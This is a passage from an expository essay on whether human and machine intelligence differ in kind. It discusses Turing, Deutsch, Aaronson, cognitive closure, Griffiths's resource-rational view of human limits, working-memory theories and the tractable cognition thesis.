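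Turing proved in the same paper that no general method can answer some kinds of questions, whether a machine or a person following rules carries it out. He also admitted that he ultimately relied on appeals to intuition to argue that he had captured everything people do when they calculate. Because he dealt only with calculation, he left open whether someone who has a new idea is also following a table.

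### Hassabis and LeCun

Hassabis used Turing's result in his reply to LeCun's claim that human generality is an illusion. According to The Decoder, he accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from, but argued that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called human brains and AI foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data, "approximate Turing Machines". On this reading, a general system could learn any task, while a universal one would learn every task equally well without assumptions. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out only systems that are universal in this sense.

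Turing's result supports only part of this view, because it concerns carrying out a procedure that is already written down, whereas a learner has to find the procedure from examples. A home computer from 1985 with an unlimited supply of disks could eventually run any program that a modern data centre can run, but nobody would call it generally intelligent.

Hassabis's other argument doesn't depend on Turing and is better evidence. He answered LeCun's chess example by pointing out that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. A narrowly specialised mind could hardly have done so many things its ancestors never needed to do. However, these achievements took many people a long time, and the rules of chess alone took most of a thousand years to reach their modern form.

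LeCun grants that a trained person with endless pens and paper is Turing-complete, so he and Hassabis agree about what people could compute with unlimited resources. They disagree about how much that matters when time and memory are limited, as in a game of chess.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, calls people "universal explainers" in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), meaning that they can understand anything that can be explained. If he is right, machines could surpass people in speed and memory but not in the range of what they can understand.

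Deutsch defended this view in *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He first argued that the brain's hardware is Turing-complete, so it is limited only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with whatever technology their rivals use. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that extraterrestrials might have brains specially adapted to grasp something beyond quantum mechanics, which humans could not grasp with any amount of extra hardware. Deutsch replied that any such special hardware would be a computer exchanging signals and chemicals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job in a human.

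Deutsch then turned to software, by which he means everything a mind has learned or started out with that could in principle change. Patel cited a literacy survey that put more than a fifth of Americans in the lowest group, people who cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could if they acquired the culture it belongs to, much as his own relatives quickly learned new languages when they had to migrate. Patel countered that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, which suggests a difference in hardware. Deutsch answered that some unmeasured feature of how adults treat particular children might explain the correlation.

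Deutsch named no such feature, and Patel reasonably objected that parents would have to be responding to something researchers had failed to find. But the twin studies don't refute universality. They measure how well people do on timed tests, and someone who learns slowly might still be able to learn anything eventually. This makes universality very hard to test, because a defender can always say that someone who fails to understand something lacked time, interest or background.

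The claim also depends on how much Deutsch allows a brain to be altered. He told Patel that an ape could probably run a fully human intellect if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. By that standard apes have the same range as people, and the claim is about what a brain could become rather than what anyone's brain can do now. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that people cannot wipe and reload their brains, and that finite memory limits the theories they can entertain. Some kinds of theory would then be out of reach simply because people have too little memory. Deutsch says in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)* that ordinary computers also have finite memory but behave exactly like universal machines as long as they don't run into that limit, which suggests an answer. People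 run into the limit of working memory every day, so the answer works for them only if they can take in every idea piece by piece, with notes.

In a recorded talk, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* (Deutsch and Siskin), Deutsch argued that progress in AI is not progress towards AGI, and that a real AGI would be a person. On this view, a program that beat people at thousands of tasks would be no closer to understanding.

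### From "in principle" to "in practice"

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives good reasons to distrust comparisons that ignore time. He argues that some differences in quantity are so large that they should count as differences in quality, such as the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book, or between writing down a thousand-digit number and counting up to it.

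One of Aaronson's examples comes from a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote in 1956. Suppose you want to know whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most a thousand symbols. With an alphabet of two symbols, you could check whether any of the 2^1000 strings of that length is a proof. Checking takes care but no talent, so a patient clerk with unlimited time could find every proof of this length that the greatest mathematician can find. But the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before even a computer finished the search. Mathematicians are remarkable because they find some of these proofs within a working life, and an argument that allows unlimited time leaves out this ability.

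Unlimited memory causes the same problem. Aaronson supposes that two people would exchange at most 10^20 bits before one was satisfied that the other was conscious, and imagines a table that lists every possible conversation up to that length with a suitable reply to each. The table is finite, so a machine could in principle converse as a person does by looking up its replies, although the table would not fit inside the observable universe. Aaronson uses the table to argue against people who say that no computer could ever pass for human in conversation. It is also a problem for anyone who relies on unlimited memory to show that people and machines are equals, because with unlimited memory a lookup table would equal them both.

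Suppose a person did a language model's arithmetic by hand. If the model uses 500 billion weights for each token, with one multiplication and one addition per weight, each token takes 10^12 operations. At one operation every ten seconds, without sleep or mistakes, a single token would take 10^13 seconds, or about 300,000 years, which is roughly how long *Homo sapiens* has existed. If each person left the next a note of instructions, as Turing described, some 4,000 people could do the work in succession, each spending an 80-year life on it. A reply of 300 tokens would take nearly 100 million years.

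People could also do much of this arithmetic in parallel. If all eight billion people alive shared it perfectly, each would do 125 operations and the token would be ready in about twenty minutes, not counting the time to pass results around. The work also grows much more slowly than the search for a proof. Adding ten symbols to the proof multiplies the search by about a thousand, while adding ten tokens to the reply adds only ten tokens' worth of work. The person is slower than the computer by an enormous factor that stays about the same as the task grows. In the theory of computation, this counts as a difference of speed, but it is so large that no individual could compute even a single word of the model's output.

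### Carrying out a procedure and understanding it

Deutsch would reply that nobody needs to do this by hand, because people can use computers too. The computer would supply the speed, but the person might have no idea why the answer was correct. The same is true of someone working with a pencil, who could multiply weights for 300,000 years to produce a word of Finnish and not know what it meant. Calculemus' *CT thesis*, a page on Turing's idea of a mechanical method, lists as one condition that the method "demands no insight or ingenuity" from whoever carries it out.

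In 1980, the philosopher John Searle used a similar case, the Chinese room, to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. In it, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the characters. According to another comment in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, any understanding in such a case must belong to the person and the pencil as a combined system, just as an AI's processor need not be conscious even if the AI is. So a person who runs a superior mind's program on paper doesn't necessarily understand anything that the superior mind understands.

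Deutsch therefore also has to assume that a human mind can come to understand any explanation itself, rather than merely carry out the steps of something else that understands it. This assumption has some support from the history of science but none from Turing's theorem.

To make the distinction more exact, Aaronson argues that knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge is more like having a method in your head than a list of facts, and that the method must answer an open-ended range of questions in a reasonable time. The time limit is essential because the same information can be easy to check but hard to produce. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 is 1,591, but few could quickly find the prime factors of 1,591. By this standard, the person with the pencil doesn't have the language model's knowledge, because each answer would take them millions of years.

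### Truths that might be closed to us

Some philosophers think human minds have limits that more time and memory would not remove. Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real. McGinn also describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It might notice that the behaviour of matter needed explaining, but the explanation involves atoms, and it could never form the idea of an atom, however much memory it had.

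McGinn believes people are in this position with respect to consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but doubts that we have any way to identify that property. Introspection presents experiences without showing how the brain produces them. He also argues that a theory of how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation would have to tell us what the experience is like, which we seem unable to conceive. Observing the brain from outside doesn't help either. *Mindmelding*, a paper on connected brains and consciousness, quotes his remark that you cannot look at a friend who is staring at something green and see the greenness of her experience. He holds that no instrument, and no change to ourselves, could overcome this limit.

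The step about bats is open to doubt, because someone might know exactly which processes in a bat's brain produce an experience without knowing how it feels. McGinn would answer that this person still lacks the full explanation, but he would then be asking more of a theory of consciousness than we ask of most theories.

Noam Chomsky takes a more general and more cautious position, distinguishing problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. Chomsky (2020) argues that if people are part of the organic world, the properties that give the mind its enormous scope should also limit the questions it can formulate and answer. In a passage that Murphy (2025) quotes, he writes that much of what we seek to understand might lie beyond us "if we are biological organisms, not angels".

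The universalists have a good answer to part of this. A universal Turing machine also has a small, fixed internal structure, yet it can carry out every computation, so being a finite organ doesn't by itself put any computation out of reach. But an endless supply of new ideas doesn't guarantee that people can reach every idea, because an infinite set can still leave things out, as the even numbers leave out 7. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), Chomsky himself stresses that people use language innovatively and without bounds, which is consistent with there being ideas they can't reach.

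### What tools and culture add

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, object that arguments for closure are about a single, unaided brain. People cannot see ultraviolet light, but they have built instruments that detect it. No scientist could model the climate in their head, and probably no physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, although physicists collectively do. Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrials who visited 40,000 years ago and concluded that a species adapted to slow speeds and low gravity would never understand curved space-time. Human biology has hardly changed since, but people now use the theory of curved space-time in satellite navigation. They suggest that animals may be like adding machines, with a fixed repertoire, while humans with their tools and culture may be more like universal computers.

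Boudry and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of access that McGinn and Chomsky tend to conflate. People have representational access to part of the world if they can develop an accurate theory of it. They have imaginative access if they can also grasp the theory intuitively. Mathematicians can work out how many faces and edges a four-dimensional cube has, but probably cannot picture one as they picture an ordinary cube. McGinn claims that the correct theory of consciousness is inaccessible, but Boudry and colleagues point out that much of his evidence is about how bewildered people feel. Quantum mechanics also bewilders people, yet its predictions are extremely accurate. Intuition can also improve, since experienced physicists often know roughly what result to expect before they calculate it. If there is a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect progress to slow as each advance takes more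 effort than the last, rather than stop abruptly.

Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who declares a problem permanently insoluble must show that no combination of tools, including tools not yet invented, would bring us closer to solving it. McGinn, who wrote that human intelligence will "never unravel" the mind–body problem, does seem to need to show this. Chomsky says only that much might be beyond us, so the demand has less force against him. The story about the extraterrestrials is also weak because it uses only ideas that people did eventually reach, and no list of those could reveal the ones they cannot reach. Boudry and colleagues accept that they cannot rule such limits out.

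In their reply to McGinn, they allow that one day nobody may be able to grasp certain scientific theories, which people would presumably still use. This is the most important part of the reply for a comparison with machines. If the tools that extend human reach came to include machines that made discoveries by themselves, humanity could have an accurate theory that only its machines understood. The reply to McGinn would still succeed, since the theory would be accessible, but Deutsch's claim that machines cannot surpass people in understanding would be false.

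### What would count as a difference in kind

Even if a person with unlimited paper can carry out any computation, machines could still differ from people in kind if they computed something that no Turing machine can. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains why this is unlikely. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which is widely accepted but unproven, a Turing machine can model the information processing in any physically possible system to any desired precision.

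A machine might instead solve a problem in polynomial time when a person with paper would need exponential time. The Cobham–Edmonds thesis, another unproved assumption, holds that no physical system has an exponential speed advantage over a Turing machine, with quantum computers as the only likely exception. A large quantum computer could factor numbers that a person with pencil and paper would need exponential time to factor by any known method. That would be a difference in kind by this test, but nobody would call the computer more intelligent than a person for that reason. An AI on conventional chips could discover a much better method for some problem, but people could then learn the method and carry it out in about as many steps.

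Bostrom's quality superintelligence seems to require a difference in understanding between machines and people, which Deutsch denies. Aaronson's account of knowledge suggests what this difference would look like. A machine would have an explanation that let it quickly answer an open-ended range of new questions, and no person could do the same without consulting the machine, however much they studied or however well they were taught. An explanation that was merely long would not qualify, because people could learn it in parts. People cope with complexity by splitting a task into steps and by combining several variables into one, and neither method could work on this explanation. An interaction among ten variables that did not reduce to simpler interactions might be an example. People could calculate its effects on paper, but they would have to start again for each new question.

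A machine might have closures of its own. Jerry Fodor, as summarised by Boudry and colleagues, held that every finite cognitive system, evolved or not, has a structure that restricts what it can represent. If he was right, people and a given machine might each be able to grasp some things that the other cannot. The two would then differ in kind, and neither would have the greater range.

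## The view that human limits make human intelligence what it is

Even if people and machines could grasp the same things, they might think very differently because they have had to solve different problems. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that people learn quickly, break problems into parts and build on one another's work because they have little time, one brain each and no way to copy its contents into another. A machine without these limits faces different problems, so it could be highly intelligent without doing any of those things.

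Thomas Griffiths, who works in both psychology and computer science, takes his method from researchers such as David Marr and John Anderson. They explained particular abilities by working out what problem each one solves and what an ideal solution would look like. Griffiths asks what all the problems people face have in common.

### Time, computation and communication

People often have to learn from very little data. They could not survive thousands of encounters with tigers while learning to recognise one. Even when a skill can be learned more slowly, a person has less than a million hours of experience in a lifetime. GPT-3, a leading language model in 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens of text. Griffiths calculates that someone speaking 150 words a minute would have to talk continuously for more than 5,000 years to say that many words.

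Developers can often improve a system by giving it more data, and this has frequently worked better than designing an inductive bias by hand. People mostly have to learn from the limited data they get, so they need biases that point towards the right answer from the start. A gazelle is an extreme case, because it can run soon after birth, when it has had hardly any data.

Griffiths suggests that evolution supplied such biases, and compares evolution to metalearning, a technique that trains a neural network on many small tasks. In an inner loop, the network learns each task from a few examples. An outer loop then adjusts the network's starting weights so that the same amount of learning leaves fewer errors next time. The inner loop corresponds to learning within a lifetime, and the outer loop to evolution. Adjusting the starting weights in this way makes sense only if the learner will have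 a fixed, small amount of data, as people do.

The second limit is computation. A machine with enough computation could plan every step to the final goal without subgoals. Griffiths mentions that expert Go players found some AI programs' moves alien because they could not tell what the moves were for. The programs had chosen them for a small expected advantage many moves later. His other example is the Rubik's cube. Any arrangement can be solved in twenty moves, but the shortest solutions have little structure that a person could learn. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and aim for intermediate goals such as completing one side. A short booklet can explain the whole method.

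Griffiths describes the machine's solution as a gigantic lookup table, which understates how much limited computation constrains machines. The cube has so many arrangements that nobody has stored a shortest solution for each. A widely used program by Herbert Kociemba first brings the cube into a much smaller set of arrangements that can be solved with a restricted set of turns, and then solves it from there. This intermediate goal saves computation, as human subgoals do. The program supports Griffiths's claim that subgoals are a response to limited computation, but it shows that machines need them too when a problem is large enough.

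The third limit is communication. A person's experience dies with them unless they taught it or wrote it down. Griffiths sees teaching, language, the division of labour and scientific journals as ways around this limit. He compares cultural evolution to an algorithm called a particle filter, in which a population can reason well although each member holds only one hypothesis. Suppose that half the people in a village think one plant cures a fever, and half think another does. This year's recoveries are three times as likely if the first group is right. If young people choose whom to learn from in proportion to how well each adult's belief predicted the recoveries, about 75% of the next generation will hold the first belief. Someone who started at 50% and applied the rules of probability to the same evidence would also reach 75%, but no villager has to do that calculation. A second year like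 the first would bring the figure to 90%.

Griffiths expects machines to resemble people where they face the same limits. Software that adapts to its user, for example, has to learn from little data because people give up on it if it learns too slowly. A distant space probe would face all three limits, since it has to act by itself with little power and a slow radio link. Most machines don't face all three, and he concludes that they can have "a different flavor of intelligence".

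These limits cannot explain everything distinctive about people. Griffiths notes that all vertebrates share them, yet no other vertebrate has writing or science. Limited communication may explain why a mind like ours benefits from language, but not why we were able to acquire it.

Language models also complicate his prediction. They train on text by people with all three limits, so they may explain a problem in stages because people do. Working in stages also helps them, because they can do only a fixed amount of calculation for each token. Human-like reasoning alone therefore doesn't show whether a model shares a human limit or has copied a human habit.

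### When it pays to stop thinking

Psychologists often find people making avoidable mistakes, while computer scientists admire how many kinds of problems people can solve. Griffiths thinks both result from the mind's limited resources, which force it to take shortcuts that sometimes lead to errors, but also to become very good at using the resources it has.

The classical theory of rational choice tells people to take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theory ignores the effort of estimating those probabilities. Griffiths sets out a rule that includes it, which AI researchers call rational metareasoning. A person should choose the computation c that maximises

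max over a of E[u(x) | a, c], minus cost(c).

Here u(x) is the utility of outcome x, and E[u(x) | a, c] is the expected utility of action a, as estimated by computation c. The first term is the value of the action that looks best after the computation, and the second is the utility given up to do the computation. People can't know the result of a computation before doing it, so they have to judge it by the results they expect on average. Falk Lieder and Griffiths use the name resource-rational analysis for the study of human thinking by this standard. Samuel Gershman, Eric Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum developed a similar approach called computational rationality.

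Suppose a driver has to choose between two routes, one of which is 20 minutes faster. At first, each is equally likely to be the faster one. The driver can estimate the traffic one or more times before choosing. Each estimate takes two minutes and is right four times out of five, and the errors are independent. If the driver makes several estimates, they follow the majority.

| Estimates | Chance of taking the faster route | Average saving | Net saving at 2 minutes per estimate | Net saving at half a minute per estimate |
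|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 | 80% | 16 minutes | 14 minutes | 15.5 minutes |
| 3 | 90% | 17.9 minutes | 11.9 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| 5 | 94% | 18.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 16.3 minutes |

The driver does best to stop after one estimate, even though this means taking the slower route a fifth of the time. Someone who looked only at the errors might think the driver careless. If each estimate took only half a minute, making three would be better than making one, so a faster thinker should be more thorough.

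With this approach, a researcher can make almost any behaviour look optimal by choosing the right assumption about how much time and effort thinking takes. The explanation is convincing only if the researcher measures that time and effort separately or uses the same assumption to predict behaviour in other tasks. Deciding how long to think also takes thought, and people must have some way of deciding without calculating it every time. Still, Cantlon and Piantadosi note in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024) that models with limited resources fit human behaviour better than models of ideal reasoners in several areas, including perception, number and the understanding of nested sentences.

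### Why a flexible mind may have a small memory

Resource-rational analysis usually takes the size of working memory as given. Its small size is puzzling, because people can learn to recognise more than 2,500 pictures in about five hours. Frankland, Webb and colleagues argue in *No Coincidence, George* that this limit is a drawback that comes with the ability to deal with new situations.

Suppose a brain has to represent objects that can have any of ten colours, ten shapes and ten positions. It would need 1,000 codes to have a separate one for every combination, such as a red square at the top left. With a code for each colour, shape and position, combined as required, it would need only 30 and could represent combinations it had never met. But it would also have to record which colour goes with which position, because a red square on the left and a blue one on the right involve the same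 colours and positions as a blue square on the left and a red one on the right. People tended to lose these bindings in Oberauer's experiments. Giving similar things similar codes also helps, because what a person learns about red then applies to orange, but it makes red and orange easier to confuse. Frankland and colleagues call the resulting restriction the "curse of generalization".

They tested the idea in a simulation of items with two features, each with 256 possible values. One test measured generalisation by asking which of two items was more like a third. The other measured identification by giving one feature of a stored item and asking for the other. When the codes hardly overlapped, the simulated memory could tell 256 items apart, which is 8 bits, but it generalised poorly. As the overlap increased, identification fell to at most about 3 bits, equivalent to telling eight items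 apart, however many items there were.

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026) proved a simple version of the trade-off in *Bound by Semanticity*. In their model, a system recognises two items as similar if they are within a certain distance of each other, and treats anything further away as "far". Let b be the share of all possible items within that distance of a given item. The system stores two random items and then sees one of them again. If the other stored item is also within range, which happens with probability b, the system has to guess between the two. Otherwise it identifies the item correctly. Its chance of success is therefore 1 − b/2.

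In the generalisation test, the system is given a new item and must say which of two stored items is closer to it. It knows the answer only if exactly one of them is within range, which has probability 2b(1 − b). Otherwise it guesses, so its chance of success is 1/2 + b(1 − b). When b is close to 0, identification is nearly perfect but generalisation is barely better than chance. Generalisation is best at b = 1/2, where both tasks have a 75% chance of success. Identification gets worse quickly as more items are stored. At b = 1/2, its calculated chance of success is 47% with four items and 25% with eight.

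Nurisso and colleagues also trained an image-recognition network on photographs of birds. The more they rewarded it for judging how closely species were related, the worse it became at telling species apart, as the theory predicts. But the proof applies only to systems that blur distant items. A system that could measure every similarity exactly could do both tasks perfectly. The proof also doesn't cover codes that combine separate parts, such as colour and position.

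To compare their theory with human data, Frankland and colleagues built a neural network that stores each pairing of features in its connections. They based its codes on grid cells, neurons that represent locations with overlapping periodic patterns, and on measurements of how finely people distinguish colours, positions and tones. The network almost always detected a changed colour among three or four squares but did much worse with more squares, as people did in Steven Luck and Edward Vogel's 1997 experiment. Its memory for each item also became less precise as the number of items grew, matching data Paul Bays and Masud Husain published in 2008.

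The same network reproduced Irwin Pollack's results on naming tones, which Miller had used for his figure of about 2.5 bits. Spreading the tones over a wider range helped the network almost as little as it had helped Pollack's listeners. Like the people tested by Susannah Revkin and colleagues, the network reported the number of objects in a display almost without error up to three, and became slower and less accurate beyond that. An earlier version of *No Coincidence, George*, by Frankland, Webb and Cohen, also accounted for Saul Sternberg's 1966 finding that the time people take to decide whether a digit was on a list they have just seen rises steadily with the length of the list. The paper's title refers to Miller's suspicion that the similar limits on memory and perception were a coincidence.

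The model fits an impressive range of results, but some of its limit comes from using a Hopfield network, which has a small capacity even when the items it stores don't overlap. Frankland and colleagues estimated that 256 binary units could distinguish about as many states as there are atoms in the universe, but that a Hopfield network with that many units could hold only about 16 of them at once. Other kinds of network can hold more. The simpler simulation is better evidence for the theory because it shows a severe limit without a Hopfield network. In the earlier version, Frankland and colleagues claimed that the human limit does not come from any biophysical property of the brain. In the later version, they more cautiously treat overlapping codes as one cause and say that the energy needed for precise memories may be another.

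The theory also helps explain chunking. With enough practice, a chess master acquires a separate code for each familiar configuration of pieces, and these codes overlap so little that the master can hold several in mind at once.

### More capacity, and learning to use it

Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi think human intelligence became possible because the human brain processes more information than the brains of other primates. They think this greater capacity was enough for all the special human abilities to develop, and they reject theories that attribute human intelligence to just one of them, such as grammar or understanding other minds. For example, chimpanzees needed about 2,200 trials to reach 90% accuracy at picking the odd one out of three objects, and monkeys needed about 3,500. Six-year-old children needed 96 on average. In a game where players turn over pairs of cards to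 find matches, chimpanzees and macaques could keep track of fewer than four cards, compared with twelve for people.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also explain how a slightly larger memory could make a new kind of learning possible. The sequence ABAB consists of a repeated pair, but a learner who can remember only three letters at a time will never see the repetition. The researchers used a program that looks for the shortest rule that generates a sequence. For sequences of up to four or five symbols, there was generally no rule shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner could only memorise them, while longer sequences contained patterns to find.

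The comparisons with animals do not isolate the effect of information capacity, since children also benefit from language and instruction. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that it is hard to measure directly. The argument about sequences is stronger because it applies to any learner, and it counts against the idea that people are good at finding patterns because their memory is small.

Frankland and colleagues argue instead that flexible codes limit memory when the length of the codes is fixed. Longer codes could reduce confusion between items without making the codes less useful for generalising, so a larger brain might improve both memory and generalisation. Griffiths's argument is also compatible with the human advantage in capacity that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe. They compare people with other animals, while he compares people with machines, and people may have more capacity than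 any other ape but very little compared with a data centre.

Extra storage alone may do little for a person or a machine that has not learned to manage it. In *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, Sathe, Pavlick and Frank (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on a task that required it to keep track of symbols. The network could access everything it had already received, so storage was not a constraint. Learning still became harder as the researchers increased the number of symbols it had to maintain at the same time. They suggest that human working memory may have become limited in the same way, because it is hard to learn to manage many items at once. The experiment shows that a learner can have this difficulty without a storage limit, but not how much of the human limit it explains.

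### Whether removing a limit could remove a strength

A mind that has to learn its methods might never develop a good one if it had enough memory to manage without it. An ideal reasoner should never be worse off with more memory, because it could leave the extra memory unused. But a person who could memorise a solution to every arrangement of the Rubik's cube would have no reason to learn a general method. They would then not know how to solve a larger cube, which human solvers often reduce to the equivalent of an ordinary one and finish in the usual way.

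The performance of large neural networks suggests that spare capacity does not generally have this effect. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that the best networks can memorise huge amounts of data, even with randomly assigned labels, yet also succeed at a wide range of tasks. They think the ability to memorise probably helps the networks find more general patterns.

The risk depends on how engineers remove the limit. If they enlarged a memory by giving every combination of features its own code, the system would lose much of its ability to handle new combinations. Longer codes or more precise comparisons could preserve that ability but would require more hardware. Removing the limit on training data carries a different risk, because a system that has always learned from enormous amounts of text may lack the inductive biases it needs in a field with only fifty observations.

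This view also makes it harder to place people and machines on one scale of intelligence. Cantlon and Piantadosi doubt that a single definition of intelligence can cover different species, because each has its own specialisations. Even on a single task, the ranking can depend on the resources that thinking uses and on what is at stake. Suppose a program always identifies the faster route but takes eight minutes. If the faster route saves 20 minutes, the program saves a net 12 minutes, while the driver who makes one estimate saves 14. If it saves an hour, the program saves a net 52 minutes and the driver saves 46, and further estimates would not let the driver catch up.

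A single ranking would still make sense if one system did better on every task, whatever the stakes and the time allowed. Griffiths's argument is consistent with a machine doing so, because he describes the problems people face as a subset of those that machines might face. He expects some features of human intelligence to remain unique to people, but those features concern how people solve problems, and a machine could surpass people at all of those problems while solving them differently.

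## The view that minds can only do what is tractable

The best salad at a salad bar depends on the whole combination of ingredients, because sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple can each be delicious and taste terrible together. A customer therefore can't find it by judging each ingredient separately. Thirty ingredients make more than a billion salads, and Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, calculates that a customer who imagined one a second would need about 34 years to consider them all. A psychologist who watched the customers might propose that people choose the combination they would enjoy most. Even if this proposal fit every salad in the study, it could not be right as a general account of how people choose, because they choose in a minute or two.

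Under resource-rational analysis, people can weigh the time and effort of more thought against its benefit. In this case no benefit could justify the time and effort required, and a much faster thinker would have the same problem if the salad bar had somewhat more items.

### The thesis

In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij defends the principle that computational tractability limits the cognitive capacities people can have. A theory of a capacity such as recognising objects or understanding sentences often starts by stating which output the mind produces for each input, without yet explaining how. Many such theories will fit any finite set of observations. Van Rooij uses the principle to rule out, without another experiment, those that require intractable computation.

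An example would be the theory that people always find the most probable interpretation of a scene. People interpret scenes in a fraction of a second, so if finding the most probable interpretation is NP-hard, the theory is almost certainly false as stated, although it may be true of some scenes.

The argument doesn't assume that the brain works like a digital computer. Some scientists have claimed that soap films quickly find the shortest network connecting a set of points, an NP-hard problem, and that proteins solve another one when they fold. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, reply that such claims have never survived examination. A soap film stretched between many pegs, for instance, often settles into a network that isn't the shortest. Nobody has found a way for quantum computers to solve NP-hard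 problems in polynomial time either. Since no other physical system is known to solve them that fast, anyone who thinks the brain can has to explain how.

### Two standards of tractability

The simplest version of the thesis is that people can do only what some method can do in polynomial time. Van Rooij thinks this may be too strict and could exclude true theories. Szymanik and Verbrugge (2018), in *Tractability and the computational mind*, mention results showing that visual search and the interpretation of some sentences are NP-hard in general, yet people search scenes and understand sentences every day.

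She therefore prefers a version based on fixed-parameter tractability. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in a time proportional to f(k) × n^c, where n is the size of the input, k is some other feature of it, and c is a constant. The function f may grow exponentially, but it depends only on k, so the problem remains manageable for large inputs if k stays small.

The travelling-salesman problem is a good example. It asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a map once and returns to the start. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10^16 routes, but if they all lie on a circle, the shortest route goes round it. If one city is inside the circle instead, we only have to try it in each of the 19 gaps between the others, because the shortest route on a flat map never crosses itself and so the outer cities keep their order. With two cities inside, there are 18 gaps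 for the first and then 19 for the second, which makes 342 routes. With five inside, there are 1,395,360 routes.

Trying every gap still becomes slow on large maps. In 2006, Vladimir Deineko and colleagues published a better method, whose running time grows roughly as 2^k × k² × n, where n is the number of cities and k is the number inside.

| Inner cities (k) | Approximate steps for 100 cities | Approximate steps for 1,000 cities |
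|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| 5 | 80,000 | 800,000 |
| 10 | 10 million | 100 million |
| 40 | 180 million billion | 1.8 billion billion |

Finding the shortest route takes ten times as long with ten times as many cities if the number of inner cities stays the same, but going from 10 inner cities to 40 multiplies the time by about 17 billion. A theory that people find shortest routes could therefore be right about maps with few inner cities and wrong about the rest.

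This version of the thesis is easier to abuse. A theorist whose theory is intractable can look for a feature that makes it tractable when small, then claim that the feature is always small in real life. Van Rooij and colleagues require plausible limits on the feature and a proof that the problem is tractable within them. If no such limits exist, the theorist has to change the theory. Showing that the limits are plausible is harder than the proof, because it requires finding out what inputs people actually encounter.

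### Checking 138 beliefs

Philosophers often expect a rational person to have consistent beliefs, meaning they could all be true together. Checking them in pairs isn't enough. Suppose you believe that Ann is at the party, that Bea is not, and that Bea is there if Ann is. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three.

A truth table is a reliable way to check whether beliefs are consistent. It has one row for each combination of true and false among the elementary statements, and the beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes them all true. The party example has two elementary statements, about Ann and about Bea, so its table has four rows. At least one belief is false in every row, so the beliefs are inconsistent. Each additional elementary statement doubles the number of rows, so twenty statements need more than a million.

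The philosopher Christopher Cherniak took this much further in his book *Minimal Rationality* (1986). He imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton, and let it run for 20 billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe. It could not finish the table for only 138 logically independent beliefs, which has 2^138 rows, or about 3.5 × 10^41. With current measurements of the proton, the computer would need about 62 billion years, more than four times the present estimate of the universe's age. A machine that checked a billion billion rows a second, roughly the speed at which the largest supercomputers do arithmetic, would need 11 million billion years.

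A truth table, however, is an extremely inefficient method. Modern programs rule out huge blocks of rows at once and often succeed with many thousands of elementary statements. Even a full table is small if a person's many beliefs involve only a few elementary statements. A formula of 10,000 symbols with three elementary statements has a table of eight rows, which takes about 80,000 steps to check. So 138 is not the largest number of beliefs that anyone can check. But the problem is NP-hard, so as the number of beliefs grows, neither a person nor a computer is guaranteed to find every inconsistency.

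Cherniak concluded that any finite reasoner should be held to a standard of minimal rationality rather than perfect consistency. This standard requires people to draw some of the conclusions that follow from their beliefs and to remove some of the inconsistencies. Cherniak (1983) had already complained that philosophers almost universally idealise memory. People can think about only a few of their beliefs at a time, so someone can hold two contradictory beliefs for years without considering them together.

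The same allowance should apply to machines. If a language model has learned from billions of documents, some inconsistency among the things it would say is no evidence that it is less rational than a person. Under minimal rationality, we can still criticize a person or a model for mistakes that would have taken almost no work to find, such as a contradiction within two sentences.

### Rules of thumb and approximate answers

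Most people at a salad bar don't need the best of a billion possible salads. They use rules of thumb, or heuristics, and are content with something good. The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford use this point to defend theories that describe people as ideal reasoners. They point out that aerodynamics helps explain the shape of a bird's wing, although the bird calculates nothing. In the same way, people could behave as if they had calculated the best answer without doing so, and it would not matter that the calculation was intractable.

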